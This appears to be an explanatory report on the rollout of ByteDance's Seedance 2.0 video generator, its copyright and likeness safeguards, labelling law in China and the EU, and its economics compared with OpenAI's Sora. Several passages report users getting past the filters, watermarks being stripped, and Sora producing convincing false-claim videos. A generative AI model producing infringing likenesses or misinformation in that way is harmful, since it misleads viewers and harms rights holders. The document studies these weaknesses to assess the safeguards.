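Reuters repeated the story the next day in *ByteDance suspends launch of video AI model after copyright disputes* (2026) but could not immediately verify it, and ByteDance did not immediately respond to questions. On March 16, sources close to ByteDance confirmed the pause to the Chinese business magazine Caixin (*ByteDance Halts Global Rollout of Seedance 2.0 Amid Copyright Dispute*, 2026).

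Two publications with their own contacts reported that ByteDance stopped the launch, which is good evidence that it did, though they may have spoken to some of the same people. ByteDance has said much less publicly. It promised stronger safeguards in February, and CapCut's later notice about the release doesn't mention a pause. The copyright explanation therefore comes from unnamed sources, but it is easy to believe because five studios and the MPA had sent formal demands the month before. The two senators who asked ByteDance to shut Seedance down can't have caused the pause, because they wrote on March 16, after The Information had reported it.

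The complaints also affected customers in China. The Decoder reported that paying users there found the model rejecting far more of their harmless prompts. Businesses reportedly had to commit at least 10 million yuan, about $1.45 million, before ByteDance would negotiate, and could use the model only for content distributed within China. ByteDance was apparently worried about where the videos were distributed as well as who could make them.

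### The release in CapCut

The pause was short for consumers. By March 25, eleven days after The Information's report, some CapCut subscribers outside China could use the model. ByteDance had added it to an existing app rather than releasing it in the standalone app it had reportedly planned.

The best record of what followed is CapCut's own notice, which the company updated as it added countries.

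| Date | Where CapCut made the model available | Large markets still waiting |
|---|---|---|
| By March 25 | Indonesia, the Philippines, Thailand, Vietnam, Malaysia, Brazil, Mexico | Europe, Japan, United States |
| March 25 | More countries in Africa, South America and the Middle East | Europe, Japan, United States |
| March 28 | More countries in Africa, South America, Europe and the Middle East | Japan, United States |
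| March 31 | Japan | United States |
| April 7 | United States | |

CapCut gave no date for the first seven countries. It said in its March 25 update that it had "further expanded" the release, so those seven must have come first, but the gap could have been days or only hours.

These dates also mark only when access began. The first phase covered only "certain users" with paid accounts. When CapCut announced the American release, it warned that the model might take some time to reach everyone, according to No Film School's *Seedance 2.0*. CapCut also planned to add the model to its editing tools, Dreamina, and Pippit over the following weeks, so a subscriber might have it in one ByteDance product but not another.

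### Wednesday or Thursday

Several press reports date the March 25 expansion to Thursday, March 26. Free Malaysia Today, reporting from Beijing, and CnTechPost's *ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 goes overseas after Hollywood copyright clash* both said that CapCut announced it on X on Thursday.

Time zones probably account for the difference. Beijing was 15 hours ahead of California in late March, so anything CapCut posted after 9 a.m. on Wednesday in Los Angeles appeared on Thursday in China. Reports about the closure of OpenAI's Sora that same week support this. Free Malaysia Today dated OpenAI's announcement to Tuesday, two days before CapCut's, while CnTechPost put them a day apart. Both can be right if Free Malaysia Today used the American date for OpenAI and the Chinese date for CapCut.

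Thursday also appears in an American report, a TechCrunch article reposted as Powered by AI's *ByteDance’s new AI video generation model, Dreamina Seedance 2.0, comes to CapCut*, which says ByteDance "on Thursday confirmed" the release. ByteDance could have released it on Wednesday and confirmed it a day later. The Next Web's *ByteDance adds watermarking and IP guardrails to Seedance 2.0* (2026) dates ByteDance's statement about the international version to Wednesday. March 25 is therefore the better date for the expansion, although March 26 is correct for readers in Asia.

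The regions also differ slightly, since CapCut's post on X includes Southeast Asia and its March 25 update doesn't. Five of the first seven countries are in Southeast Asia, so the post may have combined the first two stages.

The Next Web's March 31 article was out of date when it was published. It listed only the first seven countries and said Europe, Africa and South America would follow, though CapCut had announced all three by March 28.

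### "Quietly" and "globally"

Free Malaysia Today described the release as quiet. CapCut introduced the model as one of those in Video Studio, a new workspace for planning, generating and editing videos on a single canvas, according to No Film School's *Viral AI Returns*. Someone skimming the announcement might have taken it for a new editing feature. ByteDance had never publicly acknowledged pausing the launch, so it didn't announce that the pause was ending.

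CapCut posted about the release on social media and published a long notice that named the model in its title, and ByteDance confirmed the release to the press. It was quiet mainly by comparison with February, when the model's launch was one of the most discussed subjects on the Chinese internet.

"Globally" was a bigger exaggeration. Free Malaysia Today used the word in its headline but noted in the same article that the United States wasn't included. On March 25, the release covered only some paying users in parts of four regions. It expanded to parts of Europe three days later. "Global" became a reasonable description of the consumer release only after April 7, and even then there were gaps.

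### Countries left out

India is the most obvious gap. On March 31, The Next Web noted that India and the United States were both missing and called them ByteDance's two most complex regulatory markets. A week later, CapCut added the United States to its notice but still did not name India. India's absence may have had little to do with Hollywood. The country banned TikTok and dozens of other Chinese apps in 2020, so a ByteDance editing app would have been an awkward way to release the model there.

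CapCut didn't name Canada, Australia or South Korea either, and none of them is in a region on its list. The notice has no updates after April 7, so residents of those countries may have gained access later.

CapCut named Europe only as a whole, so it is unclear whether the March 28 expansion included Germany, France, Britain or any other particular European country. CapCut again wrote just "Europe" when it introduced Seedance 2.5 in July.

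### The release to businesses

Companies build Seedance into their own products through an API, which lets one program send requests to another. BytePlus and its Chinese counterpart, Volcano Engine, get new models on different schedules, as the reseller Atlas Cloud explains in *Seedance 2.5 Now Live*.

BytePlus opened Seedance 2.0 to business customers in more than 100 countries but not in the United States, according to The Decoder's *Bytedance rolls out Seedance 2.0 to 100+ countries*. Customers paid in advance. The United Nations has 193 members, so the release could have left out many other countries too.

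The date of this opening is unclear. CnTechPost reported that BytePlus launched the API on April 14, the day that Volcano Engine fully opened it in China. But American companies were offering Seedance 2.0 to their customers before then, and they presumably had to get it from ByteDance. The Decoder also wrote that it was unclear whether the model would ever come to the United States, which it is unlikely to have written after CapCut's American release on April 7.

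BytePlus therefore probably began supplying some foreign customers in the first days of April and launched the service formally on April 14. In China, Volcano Engine similarly began with a public test for businesses on April 2 and dropped the requirement to commit 10 million yuan, according to Wallstreetcn's *Seedance 2.0 Officially Opens with 120 Trillion Tokens as a Base* (2026). It opened the service fully on April 14, to individuals as well as companies.

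If this dating is right, timing may partly explain why American consumers could use the model while American businesses couldn't. When BytePlus first excluded the United States, CapCut hadn't released the model there either.

It isn't clear whether BytePlus has since dropped the restriction. By December 2026 it was selling the model on AWS Marketplace, Amazon's online shop for business software, according to the listing *Dreamina Seedance 2.0*. The listing has no country restrictions, but each buyer has to negotiate a private offer to get a real price, and BytePlus could still turn down an American company at that stage.

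### How Americans got it anyway

Americans could use Seedance 2.0 before it reached them through CapCut or BytePlus. By April 4, they could sign up with Higgsfield, a platform that offers many companies' video models, according to Briefly's *China's insane video AI model is now available in the U.S*. A five-second clip at 720p cost 30 Higgsfield credits. ByteDance's own consumer release in the United States followed on April 7.

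Other American companies were more cautious. Runway (2026), which makes its own video models and also sells access to other companies', added Seedance 2.0 on April 7, but only for customers on its Unlimited and Enterprise plans "outside the US". No Film School's *Seedance 2.0 is Now on Runway* described the restriction as consistent with other platforms at the time. Americans could still get Seedance that day through a Chinese company's editing app.

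Two days later, the American company fal, which runs AI models for software developers, began selling access to Seedance 2.0. fal's *Seedance 2.0 API* describes it as available globally. A promotional article, Barchart's *fal launches Seedance 2.0 API, marking a major leap in AI infrastructure*, says that ByteDance chose fal as its enterprise partner for the release and contrasts fal with resellers offering unofficial access. The article's claims about fal's advantages deserve some scepticism, but a company would take a considerable risk by inventing a partnership with ByteDance. If the partnership is real, ByteDance knowingly let American developers use the model through fal within days of leaving the United States off BytePlus's list.

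Runway's restriction seems to have disappeared soon afterward. By May, Runway's *Creating with Seedance 2.0* listed the model as available to anyone on a Standard plan or higher, without excluding Americans, and none of Runway's later announcements about Seedance includes the phrase "outside the US". Runway would have had good reason to warn customers in its home country if they still couldn't use the model. Cloudflare, another American company, also lists Seedance 2.0 for developers. Its *Seedance 2.0* page marks the model as "proxied", meaning Cloudflare passes requests to an outside provider.

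So the restriction on American businesses mostly determined whom they paid. A studio in Los Angeles might have been unable to sign a contract with BytePlus in April, but it could send prompts to the same model through fal. This arrangement may still have helped ByteDance, because an American intermediary has its own contract with the customer and can also be sued, which might make ByteDance a slightly less obvious target. But ByteDance would still be running or supplying the model, so it could hardly rely on this to avoid responsibility for the videos.

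### Why the countries came in this order

ByteDance hasn't explained the order in which countries got access. CapCut wrote only that it was expanding access gradually while continuing to work with experts, rights holders and creators. Any more specific explanation is an inference, either made by journalists or drawn from the release dates.

Most commentators attributed the limited initial release to legal risk. TechCrunch wrote that the intellectual property dispute "likely explains" the small number of countries, and The Next Web saw "calculated caution" in the choice. Leaving the United States until last made sense because the studios are based there and could seek large damages there. Runway's April 7 restriction also suggests that the United States was a special case in ByteDance's agreements with other companies, although Runway might have added the restriction itself.

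Legal risk explains the rest of the order less well. Disney's characters have copyright protection in Brazil and Indonesia too. ByteDance also released Seedance in Japan before the United States, even though the Japanese government was already looking into it. On February 26, the Japanese minister Kimi Onoda confirmed that the authorities had asked ByteDance to change the model, according to an AI-generated timeline that accompanies Caixin's article. The Japanese release came less than five weeks later. ByteDance may have satisfied the authorities by then, but neither side seems to have announced this.

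Legal risk also can't explain why the American release came so soon, because the legal threat hadn't gone away. The release was on April 7, only 13 days after the March 25 expansion, and ByteDance didn't settle with the studios in that time. *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*, which appeared after the model reached CapCut, described the dispute as unresolved.

ByteDance could have become more confident in its filters in 13 days. The Information's sources had said in March that engineers were still building safeguards, and this explanation is the closest to CapCut's own statements. CapCut described some restrictions as applying to the "initial rollout" and promised to improve its blocking of copyrighted material through monitoring and user reports. ByteDance could use a limited release to learn which prompts got past the filters before millions of Americans, including the studios' lawyers,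 could use the generator. This would fit both the short delay and the United States coming last, but it is a guess, because CapCut never said that the American release depended on results from other countries.

Limited computing capacity is the third possible reason. ByteDance was rationing computing power in China. On April 2, new business customers there still faced limits on how many videos they could generate at once, Wallstreetcn reported. A shortage would explain why CapCut started with paying users and added countries in stages.

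Computing limits only weakly explain which countries came first. The first seven have more than 900 million people, well over twice as many as the United States. Fewer of them probably pay for CapCut, so demand may have been modest, but ByteDance could have chosen smaller countries if capacity was its main concern. It hasn't publicly given computing limits as a reason for the order.

ByteDance also had a commercial reason not to delay for long. By November, markets outside China accounted for half of Seedance's revenue, according to TechNode's *Overseas markets reportedly account for half of Seedance revenue* (2026). A person close to Volcano Engine said that overseas revenue had grown nearly fivefold in six months. That period began around May, after the American release, so most of the growth must have come from more use in existing markets or from newer versions of the model, rather than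 from launches in the countries in the table.

The release of Seedance 2.5 partly tests these explanations. On July 31, CapCut said the new video model would start reaching subscribers in Europe, Asia, the Middle East and South America in the coming week. The United States was again missing from the list, though this time no pause was reported. In the same notice, CapCut made a new image generator, Seedream 5.0 Pro, available in those regions and in the United States.

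ByteDance was therefore willing to release a new image generator to Americans but held back the new video model. General caution about American copyright law doesn't fully explain this, because Paramount had also complained about Seedream in its February letter. But video had caused far more trouble with Hollywood and needs far more computing power, so either legal risk or computing demands could explain the difference. Americans could again use the video model through another company, as Runway added Seedance 2.5 for its paying customers on August 11 without excluding the United States.

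## The safeguards in the international version

CapCut released Seedance 2.0 abroad with safeguards, some new and some already part of the app. It lists each one in its release notice but explains little about how they work. A few can stop a video before anyone sees it, while the others help people recognise or remove videos afterward.

### Screening prompts and uploads

The system first checks the text and files in a request. The simplest check is a list of banned words, which is fast and predictable but doesn't account for context. Companies therefore usually add a classifier, a model trained on labelled examples to estimate how likely a request is to break a rule.

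CapCut says it blocks prompts and source material that violate its policies, which ban nudity, graphic content, harmful misinformation and the unauthorised use of intellectual property. The company hasn't published how often this screening makes mistakes or how well it works in different languages. People in the first seven countries to get the release use at least seven languages.

Prompt screening suits some of these rules much better than others. A request for nudity is usually obvious, but a request for a flooded street in Jakarta at night might be worded the same way for a disaster film or a hoax. The deception in a hoax would come from the caption someone adds later, so labels on the video matter more there.

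### Real faces

In the initial release, CapCut refused to make videos from images or videos that contain real faces. Software can find a face in a picture quite reliably, but deciding what to do next is harder. A service can compare the face with a database of celebrities or reject every face that looks real. CapCut's wording suggests the broader rule, which also protects private individuals such as classmates and former partners. But it blocks many harmless projects too, such as animating an old photo of a grandparent.

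CapCut's rule was stricter than ByteDance's rule in China. CGTN (2026) reported that in February, after the model imitated a creator's voice from his photo, ByteDance allowed videos of real people only after identity verification. CapCut's notice doesn't mention such an exception.

The software can also mistake an artificial face for a real one. The reseller APIYI warns customers that the system may classify a picture of an AI-generated model as "possibly containing a real person". The customer then has to register the picture and wait for approval before using it.

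The face rule, like the February restriction in China, covers only uploads, so CapCut has to rely on its other checks if someone types an actor's name. The notice also lists no equivalent check on voice recordings, although the model accepts up to three audio clips.

### Protected characters

CapCut says it uses "advanced technologies" to block the unauthorised generation of intellectual property, but it doesn't describe them. A common method is to compare pictures. A neural network turns each image into a list of numbers, in such a way that similar images get similar lists. If $u$ is the list for an uploaded picture or a generated frame, and $v$ is the list for a stored picture of Darth Vader, the software can calculate their similarity as

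$$s = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\, \lVert v \rVert}$$

The result is close to 1 when the pictures are nearly the same. The filter blocks anything above a chosen threshold. A low threshold catches more infringing pictures, but it also blocks more pictures of original characters, such as a new villain in a black helmet.

Suppose users make 100,000 requests, of which 2,000 would infringe a studio's rights and 98,000 are for original work. The error rates below are invented to illustrate the trade-off.

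| | Lenient filter | Strict filter |
|---|---|---|
| Share of infringing requests caught | 80% | 95% |
| Share of original requests wrongly blocked | 1% | 5% |
| Infringing videos missed | 400 | 100 |
| Original videos wrongly blocked | 980 | 4,900 |
| Share of blocked requests that were original | 38% | 72% |

The strict filter stops 300 more infringing videos than the lenient one but blocks 3,920 more original ones, or about 13 for each extra infringement it catches. It handles 95% of each group correctly, but most of the requests it blocks are original because original requests are much more common. A studio would prefer the strict filter, and most paying users would prefer the lenient one.

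In March, Chinese customers complained that the model was rejecting far more harmless prompts, as one would expect if ByteDance had made its filters stricter. ByteDance could also improve the filtering software instead of changing its threshold, which could reduce both the number of harmless prompts it rejects and the number of harmful ones it allows.

Similarity is also an imperfect measure of infringement. A filter of this kind can detect that a character looks like Batman, but not whether the user has a licence or is making a lawful parody. It can also recognise only characters for which it has reference pictures or names, and a company probably won't have these for the hero of a self-published comic until its author complains.

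### Checking the finished clip

CapCut says it also reviews generated content before showing it to the user. This check can catch problems that were not apparent from the request, since a model trained on famous characters may generate one unasked. It is also the main protection when a text prompt produces a recognisable face.

Such a system typically runs classifiers on frames from the video and may also check the sound. A 15-second clip at 24 frames per second has 360 frames, so a system that checks one frame per second would check only 15 of them and could miss a character who appears briefly. CapCut hasn't disclosed how many frames it checks, or whether it compares voices with those of real people.

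The company also employs human moderators and says it reviews content before and after upload. It doesn't say how often a person looks at a Seedance clip. Checking every clip by hand would be slow and expensive, so moderators probably see mainly those that software or users have flagged.

### Visible labels

If a clip passes these checks, CapCut adds a visible watermark to show that AI made it. The watermark is the only one of CapCut's markings that viewers can notice without special software. It doesn't prevent anyone from making a misleading video, and people can remove it.

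NewsGuard, a company that monitors misinformation, tested how much such a label matters. Its analysts made 20 videos presenting false claims with OpenAI's Sora, removed the watermarks with a free tool, and gave three chatbots the versions with and without watermarks.

| Chatbot | Failed to identify watermarked videos as AI-generated | Failed after the watermark was gone |
|---|---|---|
| Grok | 30% | 95% |
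| ChatGPT | 7.5% | 92.5% |
| Gemini | 0% | 78% |

The results for videos without watermarks come from The Decoder's report on the test. The percentages fit 40 answers per chatbot, or two for each video, so ChatGPT probably went from 3 failures with the watermark to 37 without it. Although the test was small, the difference is large enough to show that the chatbots depended heavily on the label. People may use other clues, such as who posted the video. The test also doesn't show how easily people can remove CapCut's label, which may be harder or easier than removing OpenAI's.

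### C2PA Content Credentials

CapCut also attaches C2PA Content Credentials to its AI videos. These are a signed record of how a file was made. The software computes a short code, called a hash, from the video's contents. It puts the hash in a record with other details, such as the tool's name and its use of AI, and signs the record with a secret key.

Anyone with suitable software can check the signature against the signer's public certificate and recompute the hash. If someone has changed the video or the record, the check will fail. The system is therefore good at showing that an intact file came from a particular service.

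The credentials are attached to the video file rather than contained in the picture, so they can be lost. Many apps recompress videos on upload, which can discard the credentials, and a screen recording is a new file that never had them. Valid credentials are therefore strong evidence that a clip came from CapCut, but their absence is very weak evidence that it didn't. Viewers also benefit only if their website or app reads and displays the credentials.

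### The invisible watermark

An invisible watermark is part of the picture itself, so it can survive when the credentials are lost. In a simple version, the software creates a random pattern $w$, which is $+1$ or $-1$ at each pixel, and adds it to the brightness $x$ at a low strength $\alpha$. The detector multiplies every pixel of the marked picture by the matching value in the pattern and takes the average:

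$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i + \alpha w_i)\,w_i = \alpha + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i w_i$$

The last term nearly cancels out because the pattern is random and unrelated to the picture. A 720p frame has 921,600 pixels. If their brightness typically varies by 50 levels out of 256, the last term will usually be around 0.05 once the detector has subtracted the average brightness. A watermark one level strong, too faint for most people to see, would be about 19 times as large as this typical random variation. It would still stand out if compression destroyed three quarters of it.

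Practical systems are more complicated because they also have to cope with resizing and cropping. They often use neural networks to add and read the mark. ByteDance hasn't disclosed its method or published results on how much editing the watermark survives.

CapCut says the watermark "will help us identify content made with this model" and act on it, even after someone has shared or altered it elsewhere. CapCut hasn't announced a public detector, so a journalist with a suspicious clip would apparently have to ask ByteDance about it. CapCut also doesn't say whether the mark identifies the account that made the clip or only the model.

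A watermark identifies a video only after it has been made and someone has decided to check it, so it can't stop the first person from seeing a harmful clip. Once a clip is identified, ByteDance can remove it from its own services, but it would have to ask other companies to act on copies on theirs.

### Reports and monitoring

The last safeguard lets users report content in the app, and CapCut says it will also work directly with rights holders. A studio that complains about a character can also supply pictures for the filter, so a report can do more than remove one video.

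This puts much of the work on the people whose rights are at risk. Disney can pay staff to search for copies of Darth Vader, but an independent illustrator may never learn that their work has been copied. The release notice doesn't specify a response time, and CapCut doesn't appear to have published figures on complaints. ByteDance later agreed on further guardrails with the studios' trade body, according to *MPA and ByteDance Introduce AI Guardrails to Protect Intellectual Property on TikTok* (Knapp, 2026).

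### How well the safeguards work

CapCut says ByteDance's safety and intellectual property teams tested the model extensively with an outside red-teaming partner, whose specialists try to make a system break its own rules. It didn't name the partner, and no results seem to have been published. An outside test is a good sign, but without the number of attempts and failures, it is hard to judge how many forbidden requests still got through.

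Public evidence about the released version is thin. On March 31, The Next Web reported that, according to tests "documented by industry observers", users could still get past the filters and generate "likeness-adjacent" characters, which resemble a real person or a copyrighted figure without exactly reproducing them. The article doesn't name the testers or give any numbers, so it is weak evidence about how often the filters fail. Some of those videos may have been lawful, since a loose resemblance isn't always infringement.

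WorldPing's *After Chaos Of Cruise Vs Pitt AI Deepfakes*, a brief summary of an article in the film trade publication Deadline, reports that research found the next version, Seedance 2.5, was blocking attempts to copy Hollywood's intellectual property. The summary doesn't say who did the research or how many prompts they tried.

The number of attempts matters even if all of them failed. After 100 failures in a row, the true success rate could still plausibly be as high as 3%, which would mean thousands of infringing clips if users made a few hundred thousand attempts. A good result for Seedance 2.5 also doesn't show that the filters worked in March, when ByteDance had had much less time to improve them.

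For misinformation, the nearest comparison is again Sora. Rubinson and Chomnalez (2025), in *OpenAI’s Sora*, asked Sora 2 for videos supporting 20 false claims and got convincing ones for 16 of them. Five of the 20 claims came from Russian disinformation operations. With only 20 claims, the true rate could be from about 60% to 90%. Even 60% is high for a generator from a large company with its own safety rules. Nobody seems to have published a similar test of Seedance 2.0. Sora's result doesn't necessarily apply to Seedance, but it is a reason not to assume that a written ban on harmful misinformation works.

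### BytePlus and the resellers

Companies can use Seedance through BytePlus instead of CapCut, under somewhat different rules. BytePlus also refuses realistic faces as source material and filters copyrighted content, The Decoder reported. But approved customers can choose from a library of more than 10,000 virtual people or use a real person's likeness with that person's explicit permission. BytePlus attaches C2PA credentials too.

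According to APIYI, the permission system requires the actor to pass a one-time liveness check, a test meant to distinguish a live person in front of a camera from a photo. Customers can later add more pictures of the same person without repeating the check, according to ComfyUI, a tool for building AI image and video workflows. The system compares each new face with the verified one and activates the picture if they match.

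This is a sensible arrangement for an advertising agency that has hired an actor, and it would stop someone from simply uploading a photo of Tom Cruise. However, a liveness check confirms that a person took part but doesn't establish what they agreed to. An actor might consent to one shampoo advertisement and then find their face in a political video, so the contract between the actor and the agency has to cover how the actor's likeness can be used.

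It is less clear whether every third-party seller applies the same limits. *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* noted in the spring that CapCut's safeguards might not extend to videos made through third-party APIs. In February, before CapCut announced its safeguards, Information Age reported that developers outside China might be able to access the model through such sellers.

Whether a safeguard covers people who use Seedance 2.0 through another company probably depends on where it runs. If ByteDance checks faces on the servers that run the model, a reseller can't easily skip the check, but a filter built into the CapCut app doesn't apply to customers who use another company's website. The face rules seem to run on the servers, because APIYI describes the same review and asset library that BytePlus uses. Cloudflare's documentation, *Seedance 2.0*, also includes a setting for virtual people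 from the "trusted asset library".

The limits don't seem to be uniform, since one reseller advertises videos of real people without identity verification. This is only a sales claim, but it suggests that ByteDance should check how its partners handle consent. The visible label is even more likely to vary, because a company that builds Seedance into its own product may not want another company's mark on its videos.

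### Chinese and European labelling rules

China already required labels on AI-generated videos when Seedance 2.0 launched. Its internet regulator published the rules and a mandatory technical standard on March 14, 2025, and both took effect on September 1 that year, according to Inside Privacy (2025). The European Union's rules came later and divide the work of labeling differently between the companies that run AI services and the people who use them.

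| | China | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Start date | September 1, 2025 | August 2, 2026, or December 2, 2026 for marking by generators already on the market |
| Visible label | The service adds it, with an exception | Professional users must disclose deepfakes |
| Mark that software can read | Required in the file's metadata | Required |
| Invisible watermark | Encouraged | Part of a voluntary code |
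| Private users | Must declare AI content when posting it | No disclosure duty under these rules |

The Chinese rules, translated in AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), require a clear notice on a video's opening screen or around the player. The metadata must include the service's name or code and a reference number for the content. A service may leave out the visible label at the request of a user, such as a film editor, if its terms make the user responsible for labelling and it keeps records for at least six months.

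Chinese platforms also have to check posted videos for this metadata and, if they find it, tell viewers that the content is AI-generated. If there is no metadata but the user declares the video AI-generated, the platform must say that it might be. If the platform itself finds signs of AI, it has to label the video as suspected AI content. But the rules don't require platforms to run AI detectors, and the regulator chose metadata over complex watermarks partly to keep costs down, as Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China’s AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules* explains.

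CapCut's invisible watermark goes beyond what Chinese rules require. Those rules probably don't apply to the international app. According to Conventus Law, an earlier draft excluded companies that don't offer the service to the public in China. The rules do cover Jimeng and Doubao.

In Europe, a company that provides a generator must mark its output so that software can detect it as artificial. A company or professional who uses the generator must disclose deepfakes, which the European Commission defines as images, audio or video that resemble existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. The Cruise and Pitt fight would probably qualify, but a cartoon SpongeBob wouldn't.

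Shortly before the rules took effect, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) kept August 2, 2026 as the general start date but gave generators already on the market until December 2 to comply with the marking duty. The extension didn't cover the disclosure of deepfakes, as the law firm Goodwin's summary of the deadlines in *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) shows.

Seedance 2.0 reached parts of Europe through CapCut on March 28, so it qualified for the extra four months. It is less clear whether Seedance 2.5 did. ByteDance launched it on July 31, and CapCut said European subscribers would start to get it the following week. If the first of them got it on August 1, ByteDance had until December, but if they got it on August 3, the marking duty may have applied immediately. Either way, the extension has now expired.

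ByteDance's combination of credentials and an invisible watermark closely resembles the one in the EU's voluntary code of practice, published on June 10. The code combines digitally signed metadata with an imperceptible watermark, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). The law firm Freshfields notes that the metadata also needs a secure time stamp. A single layer is enough only for plain text and for AI built into certain closed physical products, so a video generator needs both.

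ByteDance doesn't appear to have signed the code. The European Commission's list (2026), updated on November 18, has 103 signatories to the section for providers, including OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft but not ByteDance, TikTok, CapCut or BytePlus. Signing is optional, but companies that don't sign have to show national authorities that their own methods are adequate. Detection may be ByteDance's hardest problem, because if a clip has lost its credentials and only ByteDance can read the watermark, other people have no practical way to detect it. Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL.

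Since December 2, European law has required some filters as well as labels. The same amendment bans AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A general-purpose video generator can break the ban if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the company lacks reasonable safeguards. CapCut's rule against nudity and its checks before and after generation would be central to ByteDance's defence, and regulators could ask for the company's unpublished test results.

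## Demand, price and computing cost, compared with OpenAI's Sora

OpenAI announced on March 24, 2026, that it would discontinue Sora, its AI video generator, and CapCut expanded access to Seedance 2.0 the next day. The timing was probably a coincidence, since ByteDance had planned to launch abroad in mid-March and some CapCut subscribers may already have had the model. Both companies were short of computing power, but they made opposite decisions about video, largely because ByteDance had found customers who would pay for it.

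### Sora from launch to closure

OpenAI released Sora 2 on September 30, 2025, with an app that let people put themselves into short AI videos and share them. The app reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT had, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026).

Sora 2 soon drew the same objections as Seedance. OpenAI at first let users generate copyrighted characters unless the owner opted out, and the head of the MPA criticised this within a week. The families of Robin Williams and other dead celebrities complained about videos of their relatives.

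In December 2025, Disney agreed to license more than 200 characters for Sora and invest $1 billion in OpenAI. The agreement would also have let OpenAI train on Disney footage, according to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026) reported that the deal was entirely in stock warrants, with no cash licensing fee, and a source told Axios that no money ever changed hands.

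Axios and Bloomberg both describe OpenAI and Disney as winding down their partnership, which was mainly about Sora, along with Sora itself. The Next Web wrote that OpenAI closed Sora after the Disney deal collapsed, which probably gets the order wrong.

Sora was also losing users. Downloads had fallen 45% by January. *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* puts daily users at about 1 million at launch and under 500,000 later. It gives an estimated running cost of $1 million a day. If the cost was still that high after the decline, OpenAI was spending more than $2 a day on each daily user of a free app.

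An OpenAI spokesperson said that "as we focus and compute demand grows," the Sora researchers would work on simulating the world for robotics, according to Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app*. Chief executive Sam Altman told staff that the company was concentrating on AI agents and a new model called Spud, China Daily (2026) reported. The Sora team had proposed another video model for use inside ChatGPT, but OpenAI decided against paying to train it. None of these explanations involves copyright, and Disney's willingness to sign with OpenAI suggests that copyright disputes weren't the main reason for the shutdown.

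The Sora app closed on April 26, and OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* lists September 24 as the API's closing date.

### Why ByteDance kept going

OpenAI had tried to build a new social network around Sora, whereas ByteDance added Seedance 2.0 to CapCut, an editing app people already used, and abroad offered it first to subscribers. Estimates of CapCut's monthly users range from over 400 million to 736 million. Both figures are far larger than Sora's audience, but neither measures how many people pay.

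ByteDance also makes money from the videos after users generate them. Chinese production companies use Seedance to make short dramas, serials with very short episodes that are mostly watched on phones. The companies publish the dramas on Douyin and on Hongguo, ByteDance's short-drama app, and buy advertising on Douyin and its rivals to attract viewers. In *How Seedance put ByteDance back in the AI race*, Cheng describes this as a loop in which ByteDance earns from the model, the audience and the advertising.

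Some of the demand therefore depends on ByteDance's own incentives. The head of one production company said that Hongguo's revenue-sharing multiplier was 60 to 80 for photorealistic AI dramas and 40 for ordinary live-action ones. Live-action dramas start from a higher base, so the multipliers overstate the difference.

Giving chips to video made more sense for ByteDance than for OpenAI, because ByteDance had less to gain from using them for something else. OpenAI was competing with Anthropic and Google for business customers, and chips that ran Sora couldn't run coding tools at the same time. ByteDance's language models still lagged behind those of several Chinese start-ups in coding, according to Cheng, while Seedance was its only model with a clear lead.

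### Queues and large contracts

Cheng reports that people in China waited up to ten hours for a 12- to 15-second clip during the Lunar New Year holiday in February. 钛媒体's *Seedance 2.5，要给机器人打工了* describes daily queues of more than ten hours for a week after the launch, but 王's *单月营收超10亿元，Seedance 2.0撑起火山引擎MaaS狂奔* mentions only that some users waited several hours, so ten hours was probably near the worst case.

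A queue also reflects limited capacity as much as demand, and people will wait for something free that they would never buy, so payments are better evidence of demand. Jimeng began selling subscribers a faster place in the queue, and a strategy employee at a large company estimated Jimeng's revenue at 140 million yuan (about $20 million) in March and at least 210 million in April, mostly from Seedance.

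ByteDance then directed more of its scarce computing power to businesses. It had dropped the 10-million-yuan minimum for basic access in April, but Cheng reports that customers still had to commit to spending that much a year for the full version. The full version could handle many requests at once and use licensed likenesses of real people. Zhou Zhipeng, whose company makes AI dramas, got six sales calls during one hike. He worried about being tied to one model for a year but signed, expecting to spend 20 to 30 million yuan. Some smaller companies tried to pool their orders to reach the minimum.

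One platform that offers several video models said Seedance 2.0 accounted for nearly 70% of its calls. In November, a person close to Volcano Engine said Tencent was among Seedance's top three customers in China and the video site Bilibili was in the top ten (李, 2026, *Seedance海外收入占比已达50% 腾讯位列Seedance中国区客户前三*). Tencent develops its own video models, so its purchases would be a strong endorsement of Seedance if the claim is true. TechNode attributes the same figures to another Chinese outlet, but both outlets may have spoken to the same person.

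### How much money Seedance makes

In early June, 王 reported that Seedance was bringing in more than 1 billion yuan (about $145 million) a month. Later that month, Tan Dai, the president of Volcano Engine, said that all the revenue figures in circulation were too high, according to DoNews' *别再管豆包收费了，Seedance正在疯狂吸金* (2026).

Tan didn't say what the correct figure was, but the business could still be very large. He told the Chinese business publication 36Kr that Seedance had produced more than half of Volcano Engine's revenue from selling access to models in 2026. The reported full-year target for that revenue was 15 billion yuan. If Volcano Engine met the target and Seedance's share held, Seedance would bring in an average of at least 625 million yuan a month. This estimate is rough because the target comes from the same article as the figure Tan disputed.

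Claims about profit vary even more. Press reports and industry estimates put the gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of running the model, at 70% to 90%. Tan said it wasn't that high. A manager at Coze, ByteDance's platform for building AI agents, told DoNews that selling the basic model alone made no money and could even lose some. Volcano Engine could still have a high margin. It reportedly gives no discounts to other ByteDance businesses, so Coze could be losing money on a model that is profitable for the group.

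None of these margins includes training costs. A person told 36Kr that Zeng Yan, who leads the Seedance team, wanted a model with at least 200 billion parameters, and that managers backed her over some colleagues who preferred about 100 billion. A larger model usually costs more to train and run. The team also had fewer and less advanced chips than its American rivals, and lower priority for chips than ByteDance's language models.

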